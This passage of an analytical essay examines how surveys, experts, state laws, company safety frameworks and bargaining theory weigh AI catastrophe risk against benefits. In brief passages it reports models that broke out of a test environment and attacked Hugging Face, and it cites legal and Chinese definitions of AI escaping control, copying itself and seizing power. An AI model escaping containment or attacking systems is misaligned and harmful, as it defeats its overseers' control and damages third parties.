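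Tech Brew also reported that researchers who consider artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. A difference in beliefs could explain this. Someone who expects rivals to build the technology anyway has less reason to hold back, however much weight she gives to a catastrophe. Alternatively, people who want the technology may find it easier to believe that it is coming.

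### Germany and China

Weights could also differ between countries, which would matter for international talks. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), the same research group asked 60 people from China and 52 from Germany to rate its 71 scenarios. The Chinese participants saw less risk and more benefit, and rated the scenarios at 20 overall, compared with −12 for the Germans. The two groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought the scenarios were.

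The Chinese participants liked AI more than the Germans did, even though the coefficients suggest that they gave its risks more weight. Risk and benefit counted about equally for the Chinese participants (0.463 and 0.484), while benefit counted about twice as much as risk for the Germans (0.715 and 0.337). Readers can use the published standard errors to check whether these differences could be due to chance.

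| Comparison | Weight on risk | Weight on benefit | Gap in risk weights | Gap in benefit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts and German public, across people | 0.195 and 0.361 | 0.623 and 0.703 | 2.5 standard errors | 1.1 standard errors |
| Experts and German public, across scenarios | 0.483 and 0.504 | 0.795 and 0.710 | 0.3 standard errors | 1.6 standard errors |
| Germans and Chinese, across scenarios | 0.337 and 0.463 | 0.715 and 0.484 | 1.0 standard errors | 1.8 standard errors |

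Neither gap between the Germans and the Chinese reaches about 2 standard errors, the usual threshold for considering chance an unlikely explanation. The samples were also small, and each scenario received only about a dozen ratings per country. The participants were far from representative, because the researchers recruited friends, colleagues and relatives, most of them young and highly educated.

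The clearest difference between the countries is in the predicted value of a scenario that is neutral on both risk and benefit, which is +10 for the Chinese sample and −10 for the German sample. This difference has little to do with how people weigh risk and benefit. Different perceptions of risk and benefit account for slightly less than half of the gap in overall value. The researchers suggest that trust in the Chinese government may explain some of the rest, but they did not measure it.

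### Safety or innovation?

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran a much larger survey, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to choose between pairs of proposed AI regulations. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either innovation or people's safety. The proposals also varied in whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Because the features varied at random, a design known as a conjoint experiment, the researchers could estimate how much each affected people's choices. Every participant judged nine pairs, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

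People chose proposals aimed at safety more often than those aimed at innovation, by about 56% to 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. This was roughly four times as large as the gaps for who writes the rules and at what level they are written. The gap was widest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and narrower in Brazil, South Africa and India. People in China also leaned towards safety, but the difference was small and could be due to chance. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may put more emphasis on growth, which would fit Jones's expectation that poorer people accept more risk for a higher standard of living.

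The experiment can't separate that explanation from a difference in beliefs, because the proposals didn't specify how much safety or innovation they would bring. A person who expects AI to do little harm will see little benefit in a safety rule, even if she gives harm a lot of weight. Beliefs do seem to matter, since people who considered AI risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety. Left-wing and right-wing participants wanted similar rules.

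People with high incomes, high levels of education and managerial or professional jobs still preferred safety, but less strongly than others did. The survey doesn't show whether this is because they expect less harm, give harm less weight or stand to gain more from AI. Officials and executives mostly come from this group, so the people who negotiate over AI may favour innovation somewhat more than the people their decisions affect.

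Opinion can also shift because people come to see more risk. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) surveyed people in the UK about eight uses of AI, including six from an earlier survey in 2022/23. Concern rose between the surveys while perceived benefits stayed stable, according to the Institute of Translation and Interpreting (2025). Benefits outweighed concerns for five of the six repeated uses in the earlier survey, but for only three in the newer one. People could have reached this more negative view of AI without changing their values.

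Americans are also growing more apprehensive about AI, according to Pew Research Center surveys that Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, discussed with the podcast host Wiblin in September 2025. AI experts and the American public disagree about a lot in these surveys, but neither group trusts the government or companies to regulate AI. Some people may therefore oppose a limit on risk because they distrust whoever would enforce it, even if they find the limit reasonable.

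### What risk would people accept?

None of these surveys measures what probability of catastrophe people would accept in return for AI's benefits. There seems to be no published choice experiment in which people weigh faster progress or higher incomes against a stated risk of an AI catastrophe. Häggström's guess that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of death for the prospect of living to 1,000 therefore remains untested.

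Such an experiment could work much like Lundgren and Tallberg's. Participants might choose between a future in which incomes double with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe and one in which incomes quadruple with a 1% risk. By varying the numbers, researchers could work out how bad people consider a catastrophe relative to the gain. Stating the probabilities would also help separate people's values from their beliefs about the risk, though some participants would probably still answer according to their own estimates.

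A questionnaire in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) comes fairly close to measuring the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI. It has separate questions about how likely AI is to cause human extinction in the next decade or two and how much extinction would matter to society. Respondents also choose among speeding up AI progress, keeping the current pace, slowing down and pausing indefinitely. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and wants a pause probably has a limit below 5%. But a person might also want a pause because of job losses or surveillance, so the answers give only a rough estimate of that limit.

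Surveys of AI researchers have asked only about probability. In the 2023 survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 41% to 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control. For one version of the question, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. These estimates don't show whether researchers would take the risk. A researcher with the median estimate would go ahead if the highest acceptable risk were 7%, but not if it were 3%. Jones's calculations include both limits.

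A researcher who gives a high estimate of the risk of extinction doesn't necessarily see it as the main worry. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes from the survey of more than 4,000 researchers that they are generally not concerned about this threat. Some may consider extinction possible but think other harms are more urgent or easier to prevent.

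### Do experts disagree about facts or values?

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, examined the reasons experts give for their views on AI in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises and sort these into five types: current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions, and judgements about what is good or bad. They then used the models to compare optimists with pessimists and look for premises on which the two groups contradicted each other.

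The AI researcher Yann LeCun considers catastrophic risks overstated, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy believes that nobody can keep superintelligence under control permanently. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. LeCun expects well-behaved AI systems to counter dangerous ones. Yampolskiy argues that an existential catastrophe leaves no second chance.

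This pattern was typical of the debate about existential risk. Koçak and colleagues compared 9,182 pairs of arguments and found a real contradiction between the conclusions in 82% of them. They then traced the contradictions to their roots:

- Claims about cause and effect made up 40.1% of the root disagreements.
- Forecasts made up 25.7%.
- Current facts made up 19.0%.
- Judgements about what is good or bad made up 11.1%.

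Values mattered more in the debate about AI companions, where they accounted for about a third of the disagreements. Optimists and pessimists disagreed over whether a relationship with an AI could be as good as one with a person, a question that measuring loneliness cannot settle.

Most disagreements over jobs were again about forecasts and causes, but the investor Ray Dalio and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also differed over values. Both expected AI to eliminate jobs. Dalio saw an emergency that required a plan, even if people would benefit on average, while Altman did not think the transition was a cause for concern. They disagreed partly about interpersonal weights, meaning how much the losses of displaced workers count against everyone else's gains.

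Because people often leave their values unstated, Koçak and colleagues had the models fill in premises that an argument needed but the speaker had not expressed. About 42% of the value judgements in their data came from this step. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found nothing invented, and neither had reservations about 196 of them. Still, podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the reasons they give in public may differ from their private ones.

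A more serious problem for studying acceptable risk is that the method detects a disagreement only when two premises contradict each other. LeCun and Yampolskiy agree that extinction is unacceptable, so the models find no conflict of values between them. But two people who agree on that could still accept very different levels of risk, depending on how they weigh extinction against AI's benefits. The podcast conversations were also mostly about whether the danger is real. If the guests had agreed that the risk was 1% and then discussed whether to go ahead, more differences in values might have emerged. The 11.1% figure may therefore greatly underestimate how much values contribute to disagreements over acceptable risk.

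### How easily do estimates change?

Factual disagreements can also be very hard to resolve. Koçak and colleagues compare their findings with an adversarial collaboration in which experts with opposing views on AI risk spent months working through their differences. That project also traced the disagreement mainly to forecasts and causal models rather than moral conflict, yet the experts' views hardly converged. Much of what they disagreed about lies in the future, so neither side could produce the evidence to settle it.

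Some experts may disagree about AI risk because they know different things. A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many had little exposure to basic ideas from AI safety, and that those who knew least about the subject were the least worried about catastrophe. Learning about the arguments may make people more worried, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety, so the survey can't show that teaching sceptics would change their minds.

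Newcomers seem easier to persuade than experts. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After about an hour of talk and discussion, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who had heard only a little about the topic before, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

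The audience chose to attend, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. But if an hour of argument can change estimates this much, public support for a particular limit could rise or fall quickly even if people value safety the same as before. Negotiators who rely on a poll would need to know whether it reflects settled values or estimates that the next public debate could change.

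### Values inside the estimates

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to estimate the harm from 24 types of AI risk over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more if organisations carry on as they do now. The average estimate for dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception or weapons development, was 21.5%. Assuming practical safety measures were in place, the experts still put the chance above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

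The experts thought that AI users and the general public were most vulnerable to these risks, and that general-purpose AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies were most responsible for addressing them. Developers and the public could therefore accept all of these estimates and still disagree about what to do, because their interests differ.

The estimates depend on what counts as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues defined it as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Treating those two outcomes as equally severe implies a value of $100,000 per death. Jones values a statistical life at about $10 million, which would make a million deaths 100 times as bad as a loss of $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent, and that some experts may have concentrated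 on one kind. An expert who thought mainly about financial losses could easily have given a higher probability than one who thought mainly about deaths, even if they agreed completely about what AI would do.

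## What governments and companies reveal in their rules

The rules that governments and companies write also show what risks they accept. If a regulator forbids a technology above a certain probability of catastrophe, outsiders can infer from that limit how the regulator weighs risks against benefits. A limit of 0.1%, for example, implies that the regulator counts the loss as 999 times the gain.

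The limits that rule-makers set depend not only on how they weigh risks and benefits, but also on lobbying, competition, their beliefs about the danger and what they can measure. Two different limits therefore reveal different weightings only if these other factors are the same in both cases, which is rare. AI rules also seldom state a probability, whereas rules for older hazards often do.

### Limits on older hazards

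Koessler and colleagues reviewed limits on risk in industries such as aviation, shipping and nuclear power. Regulators largely agree on limits for the risk to a single person, and many use the same one, a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. They disagree much more on limits for accidents that kill many people at once.

For the transport of dangerous substances, British regulators considered an accident with 1,000 deaths unacceptable if its probability was above 1 in 10,000 a year, and acceptable if it was below 1 in a million. For fixed installations and tunnels, Swiss regulators set the same two limits at 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times as strict.

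Under Dutch rules, a nuclear accident that kills 10 × *N* people may have a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 a year, divided by *N*². The limit is 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths, and 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths. An accident with ten times as many deaths therefore has to be 100 times as rare. If Dutch regulators cared only about the expected number of deaths, it would have to be only ten times as rare. Their formula treats an accident with 1,000 deaths as 10,000 times as bad as one with 10 deaths, rather than 100 times as bad.

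These hazards are not identical, and some of the differences may come from what each limit covers. American regulators replaced three separate limits for rocket launches, each of 30 in a million, with one limit of 100 in a million for explosive debris, toxic releases and blast waves combined. The new limit allows about the same total risk, even though the number is about three times as high. If the British figure covers many shipments and the Swiss figure a single site, that could similarly explain part of the gap between them, but the difference in coverage would have to be very large to explain a factor of 100,000.

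The common limit for individuals would be extremely strict if regulators applied it to AI. If an event kills everyone, each person's chance of dying from it equals its probability, so the limit on extinction risk would be one in a million a year. Jones's planner starts the AI at yearly risks of up to about 1.7%, some 17,000 times as high. AI's potential benefits could explain much of that gap. American nuclear regulators, for instance, compared nuclear power with coal, which also produces electricity, so they had no reason to allow extra risk in exchange for making everyone many times richer, as AI might.

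### Three trade-offs

Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a limit systematically requires settling three trade-offs. The most basic is how to weigh harms against benefits. Maritime regulators based their answer on aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record. They estimated how much benefit aviation produces for each expected death, using company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied that ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances. Revenue is also a poor guide to who gets the benefits, which matters if a developer earns the revenue and the public bears the risk.

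Google gave a vaguer answer in 2018, when it promised to go ahead with AI that carries a material risk of harm only if the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". How much risk this allows depends heavily on what "substantially" means. Suppose Google counts a catastrophe as 9 times as large as the gain. If the expected benefit only has to exceed the expected harm, Google could accept up to a 10% chance of catastrophe. If the benefit has to be at least twice the harm, the limit falls to about 5%.

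Regulators can also take account of the cost of reducing a risk by setting a looser limit when safety is expensive. British nuclear regulators instead use two limits. They consider a yearly risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable if it is above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable if it is below 1 in a million. When a risk falls between two limits of this kind, regulators usually make operators keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

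Safety measures for AI can be expensive too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. In the earlier example, a catastrophe does $1,900 billion of damage. A safeguard that costs $1 billion and lowers the probability of that catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points prevents $1.9 billion of expected damage, so it is worth having. If it lowers the probability by only 0.01 points, it prevents $190 million, about a fifth of its cost. Regulators who agree on all these numbers could still disagree about whether that cost is grossly disproportionate.

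Because risk estimates are uncertain, the last trade-off is between blocking some safe models with a strict limit and letting some dangerous ones through with a loose limit. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety when the harm is more serious and harder to reverse. But a margin makes it harder to infer from a rule how its maker weighs losses against gains. Suppose a regulator would accept a 0.1% risk but knows that estimates can be ten times too low, so she approves only models with an estimated risk below 0.01%. An outsider who saw this limit would conclude that she counts the loss as 9,999 times the gain, when she really counts it as 999 times.

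### Fifty people or a billion dollars

American state laws on frontier AI contain numbers for deaths and damage but not for probability. The text of California's SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of the following:

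- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

The law can apply to a company that has neither caused nor threatened this much harm. Its main duties fall on any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Such a company must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including the thresholds it uses. The company chooses those thresholds, so California has defined a catastrophe without deciding how likely one is allowed to be.

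New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, now uses the same definition, as the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) shows. The original act set the thresholds at 100 casualties and the same $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). California also changed its casualty threshold. An earlier draft of SB 53 required more than 100 people dead or seriously injured, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

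Dividing the damage by the number of people shows roughly how much financial loss each rule treats as equivalent to one casualty. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" similarly. It gives only "thousands" of people and "hundreds of billions" of dollars, so the last row assumes 2,000 people and $200 billion.

| Rule | People harmed | Damage | Damage per person |
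|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, earlier draft | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| RAISE Act, original text | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | $1 billion | $10 million |
| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
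| OpenAI's framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million |

By the same calculation, the definition that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts comes to $100,000 per death, a thousandth of OpenAI's figure. Both groups probably chose round numbers for deaths and money separately, without comparing the two. It is hard to believe that they disagree that much about the value of a life.

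The history of the New York law also suggests that the change from 100 people to 50 had little to do with values. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the act or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, then compromised on a version that used much of California's wording. That wording included the lower casualty threshold and a different test for which companies the law covers, based on $500 million in revenue instead of $100 million in spending on computing.

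Other parts of the definition reflect the limits of a state's authority. Both laws exclude risks from lawful federal activity. Legislators in California and New York may worry about military AI as much as anyone, but they have little power over the Pentagon.

OpenAI's bar for severe harm is at least 40 times as high as California's in the number of people harmed and 200 times as high in dollar damage, but this doesn't mean that the company tolerates more harm. OpenAI writes that it set the bar high so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that its safeguards also cover many smaller ones. If a model reaches one of the thresholds in OpenAI's framework, the company may have to delay a release or stop development, whereas California's law, SB 53, mainly requires companies to publish and report information.

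The European Union's AI Act is less specific about harm. It calls for measures that are proportionate to the risks and account for their severity and probability, as Koessler and colleagues note, but that clause gives no figure for either. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lets companies define when a risk is acceptable. The act's strictest duties for such models start at 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the figure in California and New York. This lower threshold is weak evidence that Europeans are more cautious, because computing power is a very imperfect proxy for risk, useful mainly for deciding which models deserve a closer look, according to Koessler and colleagues.

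### When companies promise to stop

The companies' frameworks mostly set limits on what a model can do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally matched safety measures to particular capabilities, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also uses capability thresholds. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. In AI research, a model can reach Critical by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months.

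Capability thresholds are easier to test than a probability of catastrophe. Koessler and colleagues think companies should rely mainly on them for now, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable and a strict limit on risk would tempt companies to produce low estimates. But they also want companies to decide first how much risk is acceptable and use that to help set the thresholds. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a threshold for biology allows more risk than one for cyberattacks.

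To estimate the probability of harm from a model's capabilities, a company needs to know how many people would try to misuse the model and how often its safeguards would stop them. Two companies that weigh risks and benefits the same way could therefore choose different thresholds because they disagree about how many terrorists would try. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and what counts as sufficient depends on both values and beliefs.

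OpenAI's choice of which dangers to track also depends on what it can measure. It tracks a capability most closely only if the capability meets five criteria: it has a plausible path to harm, it can be tested for, and the harm would be severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. A danger that cannot be tested for could be just as bad as one that meets all five.

Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) that the company had stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI (2026) then published a second framework, which explains how its practices fit California and EU law, and this one covers harmful manipulation. The European code is the likelier reason for including it, because California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention manipulation. Someone who read only one of the two frameworks could easily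 misjudge how much OpenAI worries about manipulation.

The first serious test of OpenAI's Critical level came in 2026. The company's 2025 framework requires it to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until it has specified good enough safeguards. Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, as its Astra model approached that level. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached Critical and described stronger safeguards for its release.

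This is compatible with the rule, because OpenAI itself decides which safeguards are enough to end a halt. But one of Koessler and colleagues' main arguments for fixing limits in advance is that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight. A company that revises its rules just as a model approaches the limit may be suspected of doing this, even if the new rules are stricter. OpenAI had other reasons to revise its rules. In July, its models had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It has also delayed models since then. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

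### How developers differ

Anthropic's February 2026 policy makes a pause depend on the company's lead over its competitors. If a rival is close behind, Anthropic may continue where it would otherwise have stopped. Its decision therefore depends partly on what it expects others to do, and a change in its lead could change that decision even if it still weighs harm against benefit in the same way.

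Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an industry-wide slowdown in September 2026. In November, he announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He still considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits and partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

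In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also objects to the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully companies build AI and how societies govern it. This is a fair criticism of the simple formula for *p\**, which takes the probability as given. But a developer who can lower the risk still has to decide when it is low enough, and Amodei's answer would show how he weighs risks against benefits.

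Amodei wants a law that makes companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve future ones. Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Someone inferring Anthropic's values from its own practice would therefore reach a different answer than if they looked at the law it wants. Competition is the most obvious explanation, since a company that waits alone falls behind, while a law makes its American rivals wait too. The shorter wait may also just be a trial.

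OpenAI makes the same complaint about acting alone in *People must remain in control of the future*. It writes that its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost" and calls for shared standards so that careful companies do not lose out. It proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with the limits rising as safety techniques improve. It suggests measuring capability with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests.

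The company also writes that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. This ranks two outcomes without specifying what chance of losing control OpenAI would accept in return for the benefits, so it doesn't establish that the company gives catastrophe a very high weight. In September, OpenAI wrote that whether to let AI improve itself autonomously should depend partly on "informed democratic choices" about benefits and risks, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

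Others in the industry have taken different positions. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown. More than 1,100 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Zuckerberg may think the danger is smaller than Amodei does, or he may give it less weight. Their commercial interests could also differ, because a slowdown that applies to everyone makes it harder for companies behind the leaders to catch up. Public statements alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

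### Washington and Beijing

President Trump has argued for lighter rules because China might catch up, and has warned that strict ones could slow American progress, according to InfoCom. He has also played down wider worries about AI. Amodei shares the fear of China but wants export controls, followed by more regulation. He would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off remote access to data centres from there. He argues that this would preserve America's lead and give its companies room to develop models more carefully.

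Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further than Amodei. Their bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A permanent ban may reflect zero tolerance for risk, but it could also reflect a high estimate of the risk. Casar describes the target as AI "too powerful for humans to control", and someone who thinks loss of control is almost certain would support a ban even if they were willing to accept a fairly high risk.

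China's official documents also mention loss of control. The *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), from the country's national standards committee for cybersecurity, lists the danger that AI could acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to seize power from people. This is similar to California's concern about models that escape their developers. But the framework is guidance rather than law, and listing a danger doesn't show how much economic or military advantage Chinese leaders would give up to avoid it.

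Washington and Beijing could each accept more risk because of the other, even if they weigh catastrophe the same way. If each expects the other to go ahead, holding back looks less safe to both, and their rules may be much looser than either would choose alone.

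## Which bargaining arguments need common weights

Parties that weigh risk against benefit differently can still make a deal. They need to agree on how much each side's gains count only if their method of choosing among possible deals requires such interpersonal weights. Some bargaining solutions do, while others use only each party's own preferences.

Suppose a developer and a public body are negotiating over how long to test a new model before its release. If they agree on *m* months, up to 12, the developer's utility is 12 − *m*, so it loses one unit for each month of delay. The public's utility is √*m*, so the early months of testing matter more to it than the later ones. If the talks fail, nobody releases the model and both sides get zero. Every length from 0 to 12 months is Pareto-optimal, since a longer test always helps the public and hurts the developer.

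### Two solutions that work on any scale

Nash's solution is the deal with the largest product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. That product is 15.6 (9 × 1.73) for three months of testing, 16 (8 × 2) for four months and 15.7 (7 × 2.24) for five months, so Nash's solution is four months.

If the public's utility were measured in units a tenth the size, every product would be ten times as large, and 4 months would still have the largest. Economists treat this independence from scale as an axiom, a condition that any acceptable solution should meet. Treutlein (2023) lists it with three others in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a study of how agents who cannot communicate might still compromise. The other three are that nobody should end up worse off than without a deal, that the deal should be Pareto-optimal, and that swapping the parties' names should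 make no difference.

Several rules meet these four conditions. Nash's solution also meets a fifth, independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that ruling out deals the parties would not have chosen leaves the result unchanged. For example, if a law capped testing at 6 months, Nash's solution would still be 4 months.

In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rule that drops this condition and gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. The developer's best result is 12, with no testing, and the public's is √12, or about 3.46, with 12 months of testing. The rule selects about 4.6 months, which gives each side 62% of its best result. Changing the units doesn't affect these fractions, so this solution is also independent of scale. But a 6-month cap would lower the public's best result to 2.45 and shorten the test to 3.2 months, even though 4 and 4.6 months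 would both still be legal.

Treutlein prefers Nash's solution, partly on the grounds that two parties with the same goals should get more than a single party would. Suppose two developers with identical interests negotiate with one public body. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution stays at 4.6 months, as if there were only one developer. Nash's solution falls to 2.4 months, because the developers' gain now enters the product twice. But in talks about AI, Nash's solution would allow the industry to shorten testing by sending more companies.

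A variant of Nash's solution represents bargaining power by applying an exponent to each party's gain before multiplying the gains. The test lasts 6 months if the public body has twice the developer's bargaining power, and 2.4 months if the developer has twice the public body's. These exponents are not interpersonal weights, because the result does not depend on the units each party uses.

Nash's solution can also serve as a prediction, without any claim that it is fair. In a standard model that Treutlein describes, the parties take turns making offers, and the talks have a small chance of collapsing after each refusal. As that chance approaches zero, the result approaches Nash's solution. In a version where the parties are impatient, the more impatient side gets less, so patience is one source of bargaining power.

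### Adding gains and equalising them

A utilitarian would choose the deal with the largest total gain. If she added the numbers in the example, she would pick a quarter of a month of testing. If the public's numbers were four times as large, she would pick 4 months, even though nobody's preferences had changed. She therefore has to decide how the two units compare.

Suppose one unit for the public counts as much as *c* units for the developer. The total is then 12 − *m* + *c*√*m*. Another month of testing takes 1 unit from the developer and gives the public an amount worth about *c*/(2√*m*) developer units. The total is highest when this loss and gain are equal, at *m* = (*c*/2)² months.

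An egalitarian would instead choose the deal that gives both sides equal gains, and she needs *c* to compare them. She picks the *m* for which 12 − *m* = *c*√*m*. If *c* is 4, a 4-month test gives the developer 8 units and the public 2, which count as 8 when multiplied by *c*.

| Months of testing | *c* = 2 | *c* = 4 | *c* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
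| Utilitarian | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Egalitarian | 6.8 | 4 | 2.5 |

The last two rules change the test's length in opposite directions when the public's units count for more. A utilitarian lengthens the test to produce more of those units, while an egalitarian shortens it because the public needs fewer units to match the developer's gain. If both sides were committed to equal gains, a campaigner who convinced them that the public's gains deserve more weight could therefore end up with a shorter test.

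The utilitarian and egalitarian rules agree with Nash's solution at *c* = 4 because two ratios both equal 4 there. With a little more testing than 4 months, the developer loses about 4 units for every unit the public gains, and the developer's total gain at 4 months is also 4 times the public's. For smooth trade-offs like this one, Nash's solution is always the deal at which these two ratios match. Someone could therefore calculate *c* from a Nash deal, but it would not be a judgement about whose gains matter more, because doubling the public's numbers would lower the ratio to 2 and the test would still last 4 months.

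According to *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, Kalai showed in 1977 that parties who compromise consistently across situations keep their gains in fixed proportions. He called finding the right proportions "a more difficult problem".

### What Harsanyi's theorem leaves open

The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that seems to favour the utilitarian rule. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI researchers have used it to argue that an AI system serving many people should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. This conclusion follows if each person's preferences, and the system's own, are consistent enough to be described by a utility function, and if the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does.

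The theorem doesn't determine the weights. In the testing example, a planner who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions must maximise 12 − *m* + *c*√*m* for some *c*, but every length of testing is optimal for some value of *c*. One month is best if *c* is 2, and nine months if *c* is 6. If the developer proposes one month and the public body nine, both proposals are consistent with Harsanyi's conditions.

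In a separate argument for equal weights, Harsanyi imagined someone choosing for a society without knowing which member she would be. If she has an equal chance of being anyone and is neutral about risk, she should maximise the average utility. But to apply this argument to the example, she has to compare being a developer with 8 units to being a member of the public with 2, which already requires a value of *c*. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that such comparisons between people are sometimes possible but need a moral justification that utility theory can't provide.

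The theorem also requires everyone to have the same beliefs. Suppose the two sides compare a 4-month test with a conditional deal, in which a quick inspection is followed by immediate release if it finds nothing and 12 months of testing if it finds a flaw. The developer puts the chance of a flaw at 10%, so it expects 0.9 × 12, or 10.8 units, from the conditional deal and 8 from the 4-month test. The public body puts the chance at 80%, so it expects 0.8 × 3.46, or about 2.8 units, from the conditional deal and 2 from the test, and both sides prefer the conditional deal.

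A planner who uses *c* = 4 values immediate release at 12, a 12-month test at about 13.9 and a 4-month test at 16. She prefers the 4-month test whatever probability she gives to a flaw. She has to overrule a preference that both sides share, even though Harsanyi's argument starts from respecting such preferences.

Another way to get weights is to put everyone's utility on a standard scale. If each party's scale ran from 0 for its worst result to 1 for its best, *c* would be about 3.5 and the test would last 3 months. Treutlein examines a similar method, which adjusts the scales so that each party's utility varies by the same amount across the possible outcomes. He gives an example with two players whose utilities already vary equally, so the method leaves their numbers unchanged. Without a compromise, both get 0. The largest total comes from an outcome that gives one player 3 and the other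 −1, so a standard scale can produce a deal that one party would do better to refuse.

### When separate decisions need the same weights

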